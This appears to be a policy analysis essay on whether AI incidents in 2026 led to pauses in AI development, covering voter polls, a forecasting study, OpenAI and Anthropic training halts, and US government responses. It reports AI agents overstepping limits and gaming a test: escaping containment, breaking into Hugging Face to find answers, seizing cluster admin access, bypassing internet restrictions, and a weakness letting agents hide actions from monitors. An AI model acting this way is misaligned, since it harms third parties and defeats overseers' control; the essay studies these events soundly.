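AI was also not the top issue for most voters. CBS News did not find that data centres were the most important issue. Voters in a pre-election poll in Wisconsin ranked them below the cost of living, immigration and the economy, according to Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections*. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, think that voters gave legislators a mandate to address AI policy but that it is unclear what form this will take. The exit poll supports that view better than the claim that voters demanded a moratorium.

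Warnings about extinction may have had limited political effect partly because extinction is much harder to picture than a data centre. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) argues that talking directly about the most severe risks will not create the public movement needed to reduce them. It cites the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction risk, which attracted a lot of attention, but there is little evidence that it had a wider effect.

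### What would change forecasters' minds

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 22 people which events would change their minds about AI. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, divided them into a sceptical group and a concerned group, each with 11 members. The sceptics were nine superforecasters (people with an unusually good record of predicting world events) and two experts in relevant fields. The concerned group were experts, many recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the study.

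Over eight weeks, the typical sceptic spent 80 hours reading, forecasting and arguing with the other side, while the typical concerned participant spent 31 hours. Neither side persuaded the other. The study defined an existential catastrophe as extinction or a collapse from which humanity would not recover. The sceptics' median estimate of the chance of such a catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%.

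The participants also estimated how likely various events were by 2030 and what their estimate of the risk would be if each event happened. Sceptics' estimate would be 0.25% if an AI system caused more than 10,000 deaths or more than $10 billion of damage within three days. A version of the results posted on LessWrong says their estimate would rise only from 0.10% to 0.25%, but wrongly describes the event as AI having killed 100,000 people or caused more than $10 billion of damage.

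The figure of 100,000 deaths comes from a question about two disasters. In the first, AI would kill at least 10,000 people or cause at least $1 billion of damage. A second disaster would follow within three years and kill at least 100,000 people or cause at least $10 billion of damage. Participants answered twice, and the sceptics' median answer rose from 0.32% after about ten minutes' thought to 1.3% after about an hour.

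These answers can be compared using a likelihood ratio, which measures how much more likely an event is if a claim is true than if it is false. By Bayes' rule, the ratio equals the odds of the claim after the event divided by the odds before it. The sceptics began at 0.10% (odds of about 1 to 999), and a single disaster would take them to 0.25% (about 1 to 399), which gives a ratio of about 2.5. They therefore answered as if a disaster of this size were only about 2.5 times as likely in a world on course for an existential catastrophe as in one that was not.

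| Event by 2030 | Sceptics' chance of the event | Sceptics' risk estimate after it | Implied likelihood ratio | Concerned group's risk estimate after it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One large disaster | 3% | 0.25% | 2.5 | 32% |
| Two growing disasters (ten-minute answer) | 0.2% | 0.32% | 3.2 | 37% |
| Two growing disasters (one-hour answer) | 0.25% | 1.3% | 13 | 17% |
| Testers find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown (one-hour answer) | 1% | 1.0% | 10 | 25% |

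By comparison, the median at the Harvard talk rose from 50% to 70%, which implies a ratio of 2.3. One evening of conversation apparently moved that audience almost as much as the sceptics predicted 10,000 deaths would move them. But the audience had not spent 80 hours on the subject and was reporting a change that had just happened, whereas the sceptics were predicting their reaction to something they thought very unlikely.

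There are good reasons, other than stubbornness, for a ratio as low as 2.5. The question did not require misalignment or any deaths. A faulty trading program that cost banks $11 billion in an afternoon might have counted, and it would be little evidence about whether AI will wipe out humanity. Some sceptics also expected people to respond to early harm by restraining AI. If a disaster made a catastrophe more likely but also made a worldwide crackdown more likely, the two effects on the overall risk would partly cancel out. Rosenberg and colleagues believe that most participants took such knock-on effects into account.

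This may also explain the strangest result in the table, that the concerned group's median estimate following two growing disasters was 17% after an hour's thought, lower than its original 25%. Some of the group may have expected the disasters to provoke a strong response. But individual answers ranged from 6% to 90%, so the median hides wide disagreement about what would happen next.

The study measured belief in existential risk, but people can want a halt without believing that extinction is likely. One sceptic wrote that a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying should lead to the same policy as a 25% chance, because both were far too high. For someone who reasons this way, a rise in estimated risk from 0.1% to 1.3% could be enough to support a halt.

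The forecasters were also heavily influenced by people like themselves. The most informative event for the sceptics was superforecasters becoming more worried, and for the concerned group it was prominent alignment researchers becoming less worried. The sceptics' median answer did not change if those researchers changed their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think that participants mainly saw a change of mind among trusted peers as a sign of new evidence. The students in the smoke-filled room similarly treated other people's calm as information. These forecasts suggest that a warning shot that convinces AI safety researchers will not necessarily convince anyone else.

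Participants made these forecasts soon after the release of GPT-4, long before the journal version appeared (Rosenberg, 2025, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*) and more than three years before the incidents of 2026. With only 11 people in each group, one or two unusual answers could shift a median considerably.

### How likely the forecasters thought a pause was

Participants in the same study estimated the chance that, by 2030, enforced international agreements would stop or pause AI capabilities research for at least six months. The median estimate was 5% in the concerned group and 3% among the sceptics. There seems to be no comparable forecast published since the incidents of 2026, so nobody knows whether the estimates would now be higher.

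The concerned group thought a pause would help. Its median estimate of existential risk was 9% if the pause happened and about 22% if it did not. Its members also expected some government action. They gave an 80% chance that the United States would require testing of AI systems before deployment, compared with 10% from the sceptics.

The concerned group gave a 17% chance of a large AI disaster by 2030 and a 5% chance of an international pause. These forecasts imply that the group expected at most about 29% of such disasters (5 in 17) to lead to a pause by the deadline, and fewer if some pauses happened for other reasons. The limit is rough because the medians may come from different people and a disaster in late 2029 would leave little time to negotiate. The sceptics gave 3% for both, which sets no limit.

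Two-thirds of Americans supported a pause in 2025, yet even the worried experts had thought one very unlikely. These results are compatible because people can support a pause in a poll without giving anything up, whereas an enforced international pause requires governments to make sacrifices and trust each other to comply. Roussel and colleagues, who are otherwise hopeful about a moratorium, concede that greater public concern does not necessarily change policy.

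If so, an accident that raised support for a pause from 67% to 75% might matter less than one that made existing supporters care more. Both groups of forecasters also doubted that concern would grow this strong, giving a 5% chance that at least 15% of Americans would name AI as the country's most important problem at the start of 2030. The November exit poll makes that forecast look a little low, but voters can easily call data centres a major factor in their vote without ranking AI above the economy.

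The near-miss experiments and the forecasts seem to conflict over events in which nobody gets hurt. Students and NASA staff treated a lucky escape much like a success. But the sceptical forecasters expected a finding that AI could copy itself and avoid shutdown to raise their estimate of the risk tenfold, four times as much as a disaster with 10,000 deaths. Part of the explanation may be that the question stated exactly what the AI could do, which left no room for a reassuring interpretation. When the forecasters had only ten minutes to consider a very similar question, their median answer was 0.25%, the same as for the disaster. Ministers who read a headline about an escaped agent may have even less time to think about it.

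## What AI developers stopped after the incidents of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could break into software. It meant to keep the agents off the internet, but they got online, exchanged messages and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Over the next few months, OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped some of their work. Their decisions are a first real test of the optimists' and sceptics' predictions.

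### The break-in at Hugging Face

The agents were mostly trying to cheat on the test. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the test had 898 tasks, including 198 that none of the company's models had ever solved. Agents that got stuck began looking for answers elsewhere, and 93% of the tasks they discussed with one another were among those 198. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that they inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers. An investigation by METR (2026), a group that evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, found that about 1,200 agents had used an unauthorised message board and about 700 had joined the attack.

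Most of the agents already had the correct answer to their task, but they had read that the scoring would also check how they found it. OpenAI's version of the test did not check this, so the break-in did not improve their scores. Some agents declined to take part, and one reasoned that the others' actions were "clearly unethical".

OpenAI could have caught the problem much earlier. In late May, one of its teams noticed some forbidden internet access and an agent using a message board. The managers who dealt with a related outage in early July did not know how significant this was and let the tests resume. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, but OpenAI did not connect it to its own agents until 20 July. By then the agents had also gained full administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. The company believes the monitoring it now uses would have alerted its security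 team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

The newsletter Transformer called the incident a textbook case of misalignment and loss of control. Redwood Research described the agents as seeking a better score rather than following a longer-term plan, which makes the misalignment clear but fairly modest. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" for itself and for the world. Sterri and Skjelbred had expected companies to describe small accidents as fixable glitches. OpenAI did publish a long list of fixes, but it also said that more capable systems could do worse.

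The first five steps in the chain from incident to moratorium happened, at least inside OpenAI. The next step depended on someone with the power to halt development deciding to do so.

### What each company stopped

OpenAI first stopped running its frontier models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it restored a more limited way of running code fairly quickly, then decided case by case what else could resume. It also paused for two weeks the reinforcement learning of its latest models intended for release, and held back its largest planned run for longer, until 28 August.

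In one of several incidents involving Anthropic, its Claude Mythos 5 model took unauthorised actions during a cybersecurity test run by the UK's AI Security Institute. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that the company paused training of unreleased models for several weeks. In its announcement on 31 August, Anthropic described this as a pause of its higher-risk training environments and said it had also halted external cybersecurity evaluations.

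In another pause in September, OpenAI stopped training its top models after an agent got around the internet restrictions in a training run. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) quotes the company's report on the incident. Later that month, OpenAI shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, the successor model that had done worse on safety tests.

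The table compares these halts, mostly by the companies' own accounts.

| Company and trigger | What stopped | What continued | Length | Condition for restarting | Who checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Hugging Face break-in, and signs that its coming Astra model was dangerously good at hacking | Reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release | Customer products and some research | Two weeks | Stronger isolation and monitoring | OpenAI; METR and Redwood studied the incident |
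| OpenAI: the same two triggers | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Smaller training runs and tests | Until 28 August | New safety and security requirements in place | OpenAI |
| Anthropic: unauthorised actions by its models during tests | Some training of unreleased models; external cybersecurity evaluations | Customer products | Several weeks | Nolan reports none | Anthropic; METR agreed to review the incidents |
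| OpenAI: agent got around internet restrictions on 20 September | Training, testing and tool use by its most capable models | Work with less capable models | Up to 11 days | Gap closed and further attempts to break the defences | OpenAI, partly by using its own agents as attackers |
| OpenAI: poor results on safety tests | Planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Sale of GPT-6 Astra | Open-ended | None reported | OpenAI |

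Reports disagree about when the September incident happened. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* dates it to 2 September, but OpenAI's report gives 20 September. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes a later post in which OpenAI wrote that it resumed on 1 October, "11 days" after the pause began, which is consistent with 20 September but not 2 September.

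The full pause may have been shorter than 11 days. OpenAI stopped the affected training run on 20 September and "subsequently" decided to stop everything else. It announced the full pause on 25 September, six days before work resumed.

There was also confusion over the cause of the pause. In its report, OpenAI attributed the pause to the training run. Many readers would have assumed that it was a response to OpenAI's agents behaving unexpectedly on federal websites, because OpenAI had disclosed that behavior only hours before announcing the pause (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*).

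### A smaller incident and a wider pause

The September incident did far less damage than the one in July. An agent had to answer a research question without access to the live internet. When its searches failed, it found a gap in the restrictions that let it send questions to an outside chatbot. It tested the connection by asking for the capital of France, got the correct answer, and then sent 18 more questions.

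OpenAI had assumed that agents in this environment could not reach the internet and that its monitors would catch any that did. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the monitors sent an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours before someone stopped it by hand.

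In July, OpenAI paused part of its reinforcement learning after agents broke into another company. In September, it paused nearly all tool use by its best models after an agent asked a chatbot some questions. The second pause was broader than the first, but it should have been weaker if companies got used to incidents, as Yudkowsky and Soares expect people to. The broader pause fits O'Donovan's finding that governments become more willing to act as they gain experience of a problem. But these are two decisions by one company. The September incident also violated a specific assumption on which OpenAI had based its safety case, and any careful engineer would stop to check what else depended on that assumption.

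As part of its checks, OpenAI had teams of its own agents attack its research environments, and they found previously unknown flaws that let them escape, move between systems and reach the internet. OpenAI says it fixed these flaws before restarting. It also decided never to resume training the model that had caused the incident, even though the training had already been penalising that behaviour correctly. According to TechSpot, it planned a new training run with improvements to the model's alignment.

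That last decision did more than fix the network, because a company that saw the incident purely as a networking fault would have closed the gap and continued with the same model.

### Why the companies stopped

OpenAI attributed its August slowdown to the Hugging Face break-in and to evidence, assessed in early August, that Astra might be able to find and exploit security flaws in well-protected systems without human help. Astra had no part in the break-in. The first halt to research work came immediately after the break-in, so it supports the hopeful case fairly well. The long hold on the largest training run is weaker support, because OpenAI might have delayed that run over Astra's abilities anyway.

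Employees may also have contributed to the August pauses. After the incidents, more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to help build a mechanism that could slow frontier development if needed. Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, both signed it, and Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it within hours. Roon, an X account that many people believe belongs to an OpenAI researcher, suggested that the pauses were a success for the letter.

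The timing makes this possible for the later measures but not for the first ones. OpenAI linked its agents to the attack on 20 July and restricted its research clusters at once, whereas The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) covered the letter on 30 July. The newsletter also listed the objections that quickly followed, including that the industry was asking Washington to stop work it could stop itself. OpenAI and Anthropic stopped some of that work in August, which partly answered the objection.

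By the end of August, Anthropic and OpenAI had each stopped some training without waiting for the other. This is surprising because, in game theory models, a developer usually gains little by pausing alone. Anthropic's June pledge to slow down had applied only if every rival did the same, according to Tech Trenches. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that the whole field would have to coordinate on safety standards but that OpenAI "will act unilaterally in the meantime" (The Tribune's *OpenAI pauses frontier reinforcement learning*).

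One explanation is that the danger fell partly on the developer itself. In the models, a catastrophe harms everyone, so a company's restraint mostly benefits others. In July, the agents had taken over part of OpenAI's research infrastructure and exposed the company to lawsuits and investigations. OpenAI would have had good reason to stop and tighten security even if it cared about nobody else. The pauses were also short, and a company that stops for two weeks gives up much less of its lead than one that stops until an international agreement is ready.

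If this is right, incidents should continue to lead to pauses that last about as long as the repairs. They won't necessarily lead companies to pause until researchers know how to make much more capable systems safe, because a company would bear most of the burden of such a pause and receive only part of the benefit.

Even some people who oppose a general halt approved of OpenAI's slowdown. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes a commentator known as janus, who thinks an AI pause would probably be bad but considered OpenAI's decision wise. Janus was also surprised that OpenAI was the first company to slow down publicly for safety reasons.

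In the hopeful case, some developers who were not involved in an incident would pause as well, but there is little sign of that. Anthropic paused, but its own models had misbehaved first. Meta had also acknowledged a hacking incident, but the payments news site PYMNTS headlined its August report *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*.

### Amodei's call to slow down

On 12 September, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay that cited the Hugging Face incident and called on the industry to slow down enough for safety work to keep up. He proposed that companies coordinate, countries cooperate, and outside evaluators work inside AI companies with much the same access as employees. Anthropic immediately committed to using such evaluators.

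Altman endorsed the essay, and OpenAI made the same commitment on evaluators. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, also endorsed it, according to an essay in War on the Rocks. Altman had already told OpenAI's staff that he might try to coordinate a voluntary pause with rivals (Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*). Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, said that AI labs that cannot control their systems should shut down, according to another TechSpot headline. The technology analyst Ben Thompson called Amodei's proposal unrealistic and aimed mostly at political control of AI.

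Rivals agreed in public that they should all slow down, which is a remarkable change from a few years earlier, and the July incident clearly contributed to it. But agreeing on a pace is legally risky for competitors. TechSpot reports that Altman's support for Amodei helped trigger an antitrust lawsuit. A joint pause may need help from a government, though any company can stop its own training without asking anyone.

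### The delay that no incident caused

Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model from November to January, but by Amodei's account it did so to meet a higher standard of alignment and security, not because of any incident. If so, the delay is weaker evidence that incidents lead to pauses than its length and timing suggest. It lasted at least six weeks, longer than either of OpenAI's pauses, and came within months of the most serious AI incidents yet.

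The delay could still count as an indirect effect of the July incident. The incident may have helped convince Amodei that the whole field was moving too fast, and he may then have raised the standard that led to the delay. His September essay makes that plausible. A series of events could have changed what he considered safe enough even if no single event triggered the decision.

There are reasons to doubt this, though. Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June and began moving about 150 product engineers to security work in April, both before July. In its share prospectus, it also explained the later delay as a way to strengthen its protection against theft of the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The danger of theft comes mainly from people, so a company could worry about it without having seen an agent misbehave.

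Suppose, with invented numbers, that Anthropic had a 30% chance of delaying this model without the summer's incidents and a 50% chance with them. If the incidents could only have made a delay more likely, there is a 40% chance that the delay would not have happened without them. That would support the hopeful case somewhat, but much less than if a company stopped and named an incident as the reason.

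Amodei still opposed a pause after months of incidents, partly because he worried that authoritarian states might get ahead. Mowshowitz wants him to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included everyone. In January, Amodei said he would prefer a pause if every competitor joined it, so it is unclear whether he now objects to any pause or only to one without China.

### What a delay costs

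Commercial pressure is the obvious reason to expect pauses to be short. When OpenAI and Anthropic announced their pauses in August, both were reportedly preparing to go public at valuations of around a trillion dollars. Nolan observed that they seemed to be competing to look more attentive to safety, while taking care not to slow down so much that customers left for a better model.

Anthropic chose to delay pretraining a new frontier model "for more than a month", according to the prospectus it filed on 26 October, as quoted by Tech Trenches. The company also warned investors in the prospectus that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors" and cost revenue. Its shares began trading on 19 November, in an offering worth $81 billion.

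Eleven days later, when Amodei's essay brought the delay into the headlines, Anthropic's share price rose by about 7%. Investors evidently did not treat the news as a disaster, but the rise is weak evidence about whether they reward caution. The delay had been public for five weeks, so the price probably reflected it already. The index company MSCI was also adding Anthropic to its global indexes that day, which forced funds that track those indexes to buy the shares.

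Both companies kept releasing models throughout. OpenAI restarted its largest training run on 28 August and released GPT-6 Astra six days later. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called the model a "generational leap" and said he personally believed the company had reached AGI. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's September essay, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 ten days before its shares began trading.

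The pauses were still real. The models a company sells today come from training it did months ago, so a halt in August mostly affects what it can sell the following winter or spring. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) also describes delays to parts of Astra's development and release while the company strengthened its safeguards. But neither company had to give up much revenue straight away, and a pause that cut off current sales would be a much harder test of a company's willingness to stop.

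Demand for computing power may make a training pause cheaper, because a company short of chips can use some of the chips it is not training on to serve customers. Astra was so popular in its first days that OpenAI temporarily stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan, to save capacity for existing ones. The research halts still cost money, because companies have to pay for staff and data centres whether or not they are producing a better model.

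OpenAI wrote that the new security work had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", but it gave a figure only for monitoring. It estimated that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power needed to run the models it monitors. Unlike a two-week pause, this extra computing continues for as long as the monitoring does.

Amodei answered that six weeks was "very substantial" in a race where leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. METR's findings partly support him. Its staff worked inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October and concluded that capability on well-specified tasks was improving about twice as fast as before, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. At twice the earlier speed, six weeks without any progress would mean losing as much progress as twelve weeks would have before. Anthropic lost less than that, because research and later stages of training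 could continue.

### Whether outsiders can check

Nobody outside Anthropic can check the dates of its delay, as Tech Trenches complains, and commenters on StanislavKrym's post disagreed about whether to believe them. One asked whether Anthropic might have just finished pretraining some models and moved on to later stages as it normally does, so that the "delay" would have happened anyway. Another replied that lying so publicly about a delay would be egregious and that somebody would blow the whistle. A third thought that Anthropic would not throw away its reputation for such a small gain.

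The prospectus is better evidence than any of these comments that Anthropic did delay something, because false statements in a prospectus carry legal risk. It does not show how much difference the delay made.

Outsiders had more access to the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI invited METR and Redwood in for two days at the end of July, and let them return twice in August when they raised questions about the data or found gaps in it. METR wrote that the wider datasets greatly strengthened its report. The War on the Rocks essay points out that this scrutiny began only after OpenAI had found the problem, and that OpenAI chose the period to examine and supplied most of the data. The essay warns that voluntary slowdowns may become "performative restraint", in which companies announce safeguards but still decide what counts as safe.

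METR and Redwood were investigating what the agents had done, not whether OpenAI was ready to resume training. Their later work shows why assessing readiness also matters. On 22 October, three weeks after OpenAI restarted training, they reported new weaknesses from a pilot review earlier in the year, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. OpenAI told them it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes.

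The evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September could do that sort of checking. Mowshowitz thinks the promise was excellent but has not fully held up in practice, because companies have trade secrets to protect and full access is expensive and annoying. METR's long visit to Anthropic was also limited. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and the visit ended before November, when the delayed training would have begun.

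Neither company claims that voluntary restraint is enough. Amodei wrote that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution", and Anthropic said in August that it wanted a lawful and verifiable way for the industry to coordinate its pace. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, called the August pauses a good first step. He wants companies to replace ad hoc decisions with slowdowns that others can predict and verify.

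Fudenberg and Koh's models suggest that verification matters for rivals as well as for the public. Meta and xAI could read about Anthropic's delay in the news, but they had no way to check whether its computers were idle. Anthropic also announced the delay after it had begun and gave a provisional end date, so a rival that wanted to match it had little time to agree.

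## What governments did after the incidents of 2026

By early December 2026, more than four months after OpenAI traced the Hugging Face break-in to its own agents, no government appears to have ordered all AI companies to stop at the same time, which would have meant they didn't have to wait for one another. The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, reports that the American bill to pause advanced AI development has not become law. On 30 November Amodei was still asking Congress for a much milder limit, which he would have had little reason to do if a moratorium were already in force.

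Governments responded with summits, inquiries, draft laws and a voluntary agreement, nearly all of which leave developers free to continue training. The most binding new restrictions came from American towns, where voters limited data centre construction, mostly for reasons that had little to do with AI misalignment.

### The White House

Before the break-in, President Donald Trump preferred voluntary measures. In June he signed an order creating a voluntary process for developers to share models with the government before release, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. His administration's Executive Order 14409 rules out requiring companies to get a licence before releasing a new model.

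The incidents did not visibly change Trump's mind. In mid-September he called the issue a "hoax" and wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). A week later he told the UN General Assembly, "We're going to encourage it, not rein it in", as quoted in Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. By November he conceded that the technology had "some bad elements" and that "we have to watch it", according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. ("SI" is short for "super intelligence", the term Trump has told officials to use instead of AI.) But he still opposed anything that would "control or stifle" it.

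Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, did not object to companies slowing down on their own. He told reporters that they could "self-police" and did not need the government to tell them to slow down.

The administration's main agreement with the companies followed this approach. On 29 September, Trump and six technology companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed an accord that covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary and not enforceable in court. An auditor could still be useful if its reports let rivals check on one another, but the accord does not oblige any company to stop training, whatever an auditor finds.

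Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026), a law firm's monthly summary, links the White House meeting that day to OpenAI's decision to cancel GPT-6.1 Astra, which became public on 28 September. The cancellation cannot be the whole explanation, because Johnson had said on 15 September that he and Trump were already "summoning" AI leaders to the White House.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and antitrust law, is also investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies. An official confirmed the inquiry on 30 September, according to Reuters' *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). Axios' *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* (2026) reports that it began before OpenAI disclosed its part in the break-in. If so, the disclosure did not prompt the inquiry, though it may have given investigators more to ask about.

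### Permission to slow down together

Antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors, because companies that agree to produce less can usually charge more. A joint pause is an agreement to produce less, at least for a while. In September Amodei asked the government for a "narrow waiver" to let rivals hold certain conversations about safety. By October, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, AI companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption to let them coordinate a slowdown.

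The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, disliked the idea, saying that "all of my alarm bells go off" when companies ask for new regulations and an antitrust exemption together (The Indian Express, *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). He worried that the regulations would keep new competitors out while the exemption let existing companies stop competing. He was giving a personal opinion and did not name Anthropic, but he runs one of the agencies that would decide whether to sue.

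Some critics thought the companies did not need a waiver. Antitrust experts pointed to existing legal doctrines and to an earlier official statement that companies may share information about cybersecurity. OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, said his company had been discussing safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks without a waiver. OpenAI and Anthropic were also negotiating a binding agreement to test each other's commercial models for weaknesses, according to Fladgate.

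A company could fairly easily defend telling a rival about a security flaw under the doctrines the experts mentioned, but agreeing with that rival to postpone a product until March is much closer to what antitrust law exists to prevent. The company's lawyers might well advise against such an agreement even if a court would eventually allow it.

Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the Canadian AI company Cohere, objected that a small group of companies should not write the rules for everyone while protected by a waiver. His objection would be weaker if a public authority set and published the terms of the pause and applied them to every frontier developer. Companies would then be following an order and would have much less need of a waiver. Amodei made a similar proposal in November, that Congress require developers to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help build the next one. Freedom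 Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) adds that a qualified agency could extend the wait. David Sacks, a White House adviser, called the plan regulatory capture, meaning that companies would shape the rules to suit themselves (AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026)).

The administration has therefore been hostile both to letting companies slow down together and to requiring them to slow down. It does not object to a company slowing down alone, but a developer stands to lose the most by doing so.

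### A bill to pause and a bill to supervise

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act is the proposal closest to a moratorium. Sanders introduced the Senate version, S. 5493, on 23 September, and Casar introduced the House version, H.R. 10538, the next day. The Senate bill went to the Commerce, Science, and Transportation Committee and the House bill to the Oversight and Government Reform Committee.

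According to The Standard, the House bill generally covers AI systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations (single calculations), and a new Secretary of Artificial Intelligence would adjust this threshold every year. A chip that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second would take about 317 years to reach 10²⁵, while 10,000 such chips would take less than 12 days. The threshold would exclude most university laboratories and small firms but not frontier developers.

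During the pause, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune a covered system, or deploy one that was not already released. These rules are much stricter than anything the companies did in 2026. Under them, Anthropic could not have postponed pretraining while continuing with the later stages, and OpenAI could not have restarted reinforcement learning after two weeks. Unless the final text makes an exception for repairs, the pause might also stop a company from retraining a released model to remove a dangerous behavior.

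The pause would last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had a full staff and had issued its safety rules, so it would have no fixed end date. A president who disliked the law could shorten the pause by rushing out weak rules. Slow hiring would lengthen it, as would a refusal by Congress to fund the department. The penalties include prison terms of up to 20 years and a ten-year ban from the industry.

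Some of the bill's permanent provisions might apply to existing models. The bill would ban systems with what Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) calls "superintelligence precursor characteristics", such as the ability to deceive humans or modify themselves. Crowell & Moring describes similar criteria as part of the definition of superintelligence, including the ability to get into secured systems without authorisation, which OpenAI's agents did in July. According to the sponsors' summary, the department would supervise the removal of such capabilities, which is less drastic than a ban.

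A safety researcher at OpenAI and a software engineer at Google DeepMind have publicly endorsed the bill, according to the Los Angeles Times. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, credited the sponsors with taking the danger seriously but called for "a more measured approach". If a group that campaigns on AI risk will not endorse the bill, its sponsors will struggle to win over less worried senators.

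In June, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced a more modest bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. It would make developers report incidents, assess their models continually and submit to independent audits. It would also let the Secretary of Commerce issue an emergency order suspending a company's development or internal use of a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk".

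| | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Introduced | September 2026, after the break-in | June 2026, before it |
| What would halt development | The law itself | An emergency order by the Secretary of Commerce |
| Who would have to stop | Everyone working on covered systems | The developer that received the order |
| What officials would have to show | Nothing | An imminent catastrophic risk |
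| Main supporters | Progressive Democrats and Sanders, an independent | Members of both parties |

An emergency order would stop one developer and let its rivals continue, so there would be no moratorium unless the Secretary issued orders to every company. The Hugging Face break-in probably would not have justified even one order, because nobody was hurt and OpenAI had contained the agents by the time it told the public. The Secretary also works for a president who calls the danger a hoax.

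Trahan is now rewriting the bill and may go ahead without Obernolte, who has not agreed to her changes. Lau and colleagues cite a report that her version would require more incident reporting, as well as disclosures and audits when AI systems help build new models. The original would override state laws on AI development for three years, which some safety advocates disliked, but hers would override only those weaker than the bill. The changes make the bill more attractive to Democrats but may lose some of the Republican support it needs.

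Other proposals respond more directly to the incidents. Crowell & Moring list two that would let people sue the developers or operators of agents that hack computers. A third, the AI Kill Switch Act, would require companies to keep the technical means to shut down their systems, and would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown after certain catastrophes. All three deal with an agent that has already done something wrong, and a company could comply with them while training a more capable model.

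### What the new Congress can pass

In January Democrats will control both chambers, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. They can pass a moratorium bill in the House without Republican votes. In the Senate, if every Democrat supported the bill, they would still need four Republicans to overcome a filibuster, though they could abolish the filibuster by changing the Senate's rules. They cannot abolish the president's veto, and overriding one would take 11 Republican senators and, on the current count, 31 Republican representatives.

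Some AI bills could attract enough Republicans for the Senate to override a veto. On 9 November the Senate voted 73 to 25, six more votes than an override needs, to advance a bill that would protect household electricity customers from some of the costs of data centres and change how the federal government issues permits. But senators can support cheaper electricity without thinking about misaligned agents, and the vote came before the amendment stage.

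Democratic committee chairs can still hold hearings, demand documents and subpoena executives without Trump's signature, and several have promised to. Their agenda includes safety incidents that companies have not disclosed. If investigators found that a company had hidden a serious one, they could make it public.

The party has not agreed on who should do this. Hakeem Jeffries, the likely Speaker, has not ruled out a special committee on AI, but Lau and colleagues cite a report that some incoming chairs are lobbying against one to protect their own committees' jurisdiction. Members of both parties have founded an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus in the House. When an AI system malfunctions, the caucus plans to use its members' contacts to quickly work out what happened and advise Congress. This could help after the next incident, when companies will offer their own explanations within hours.

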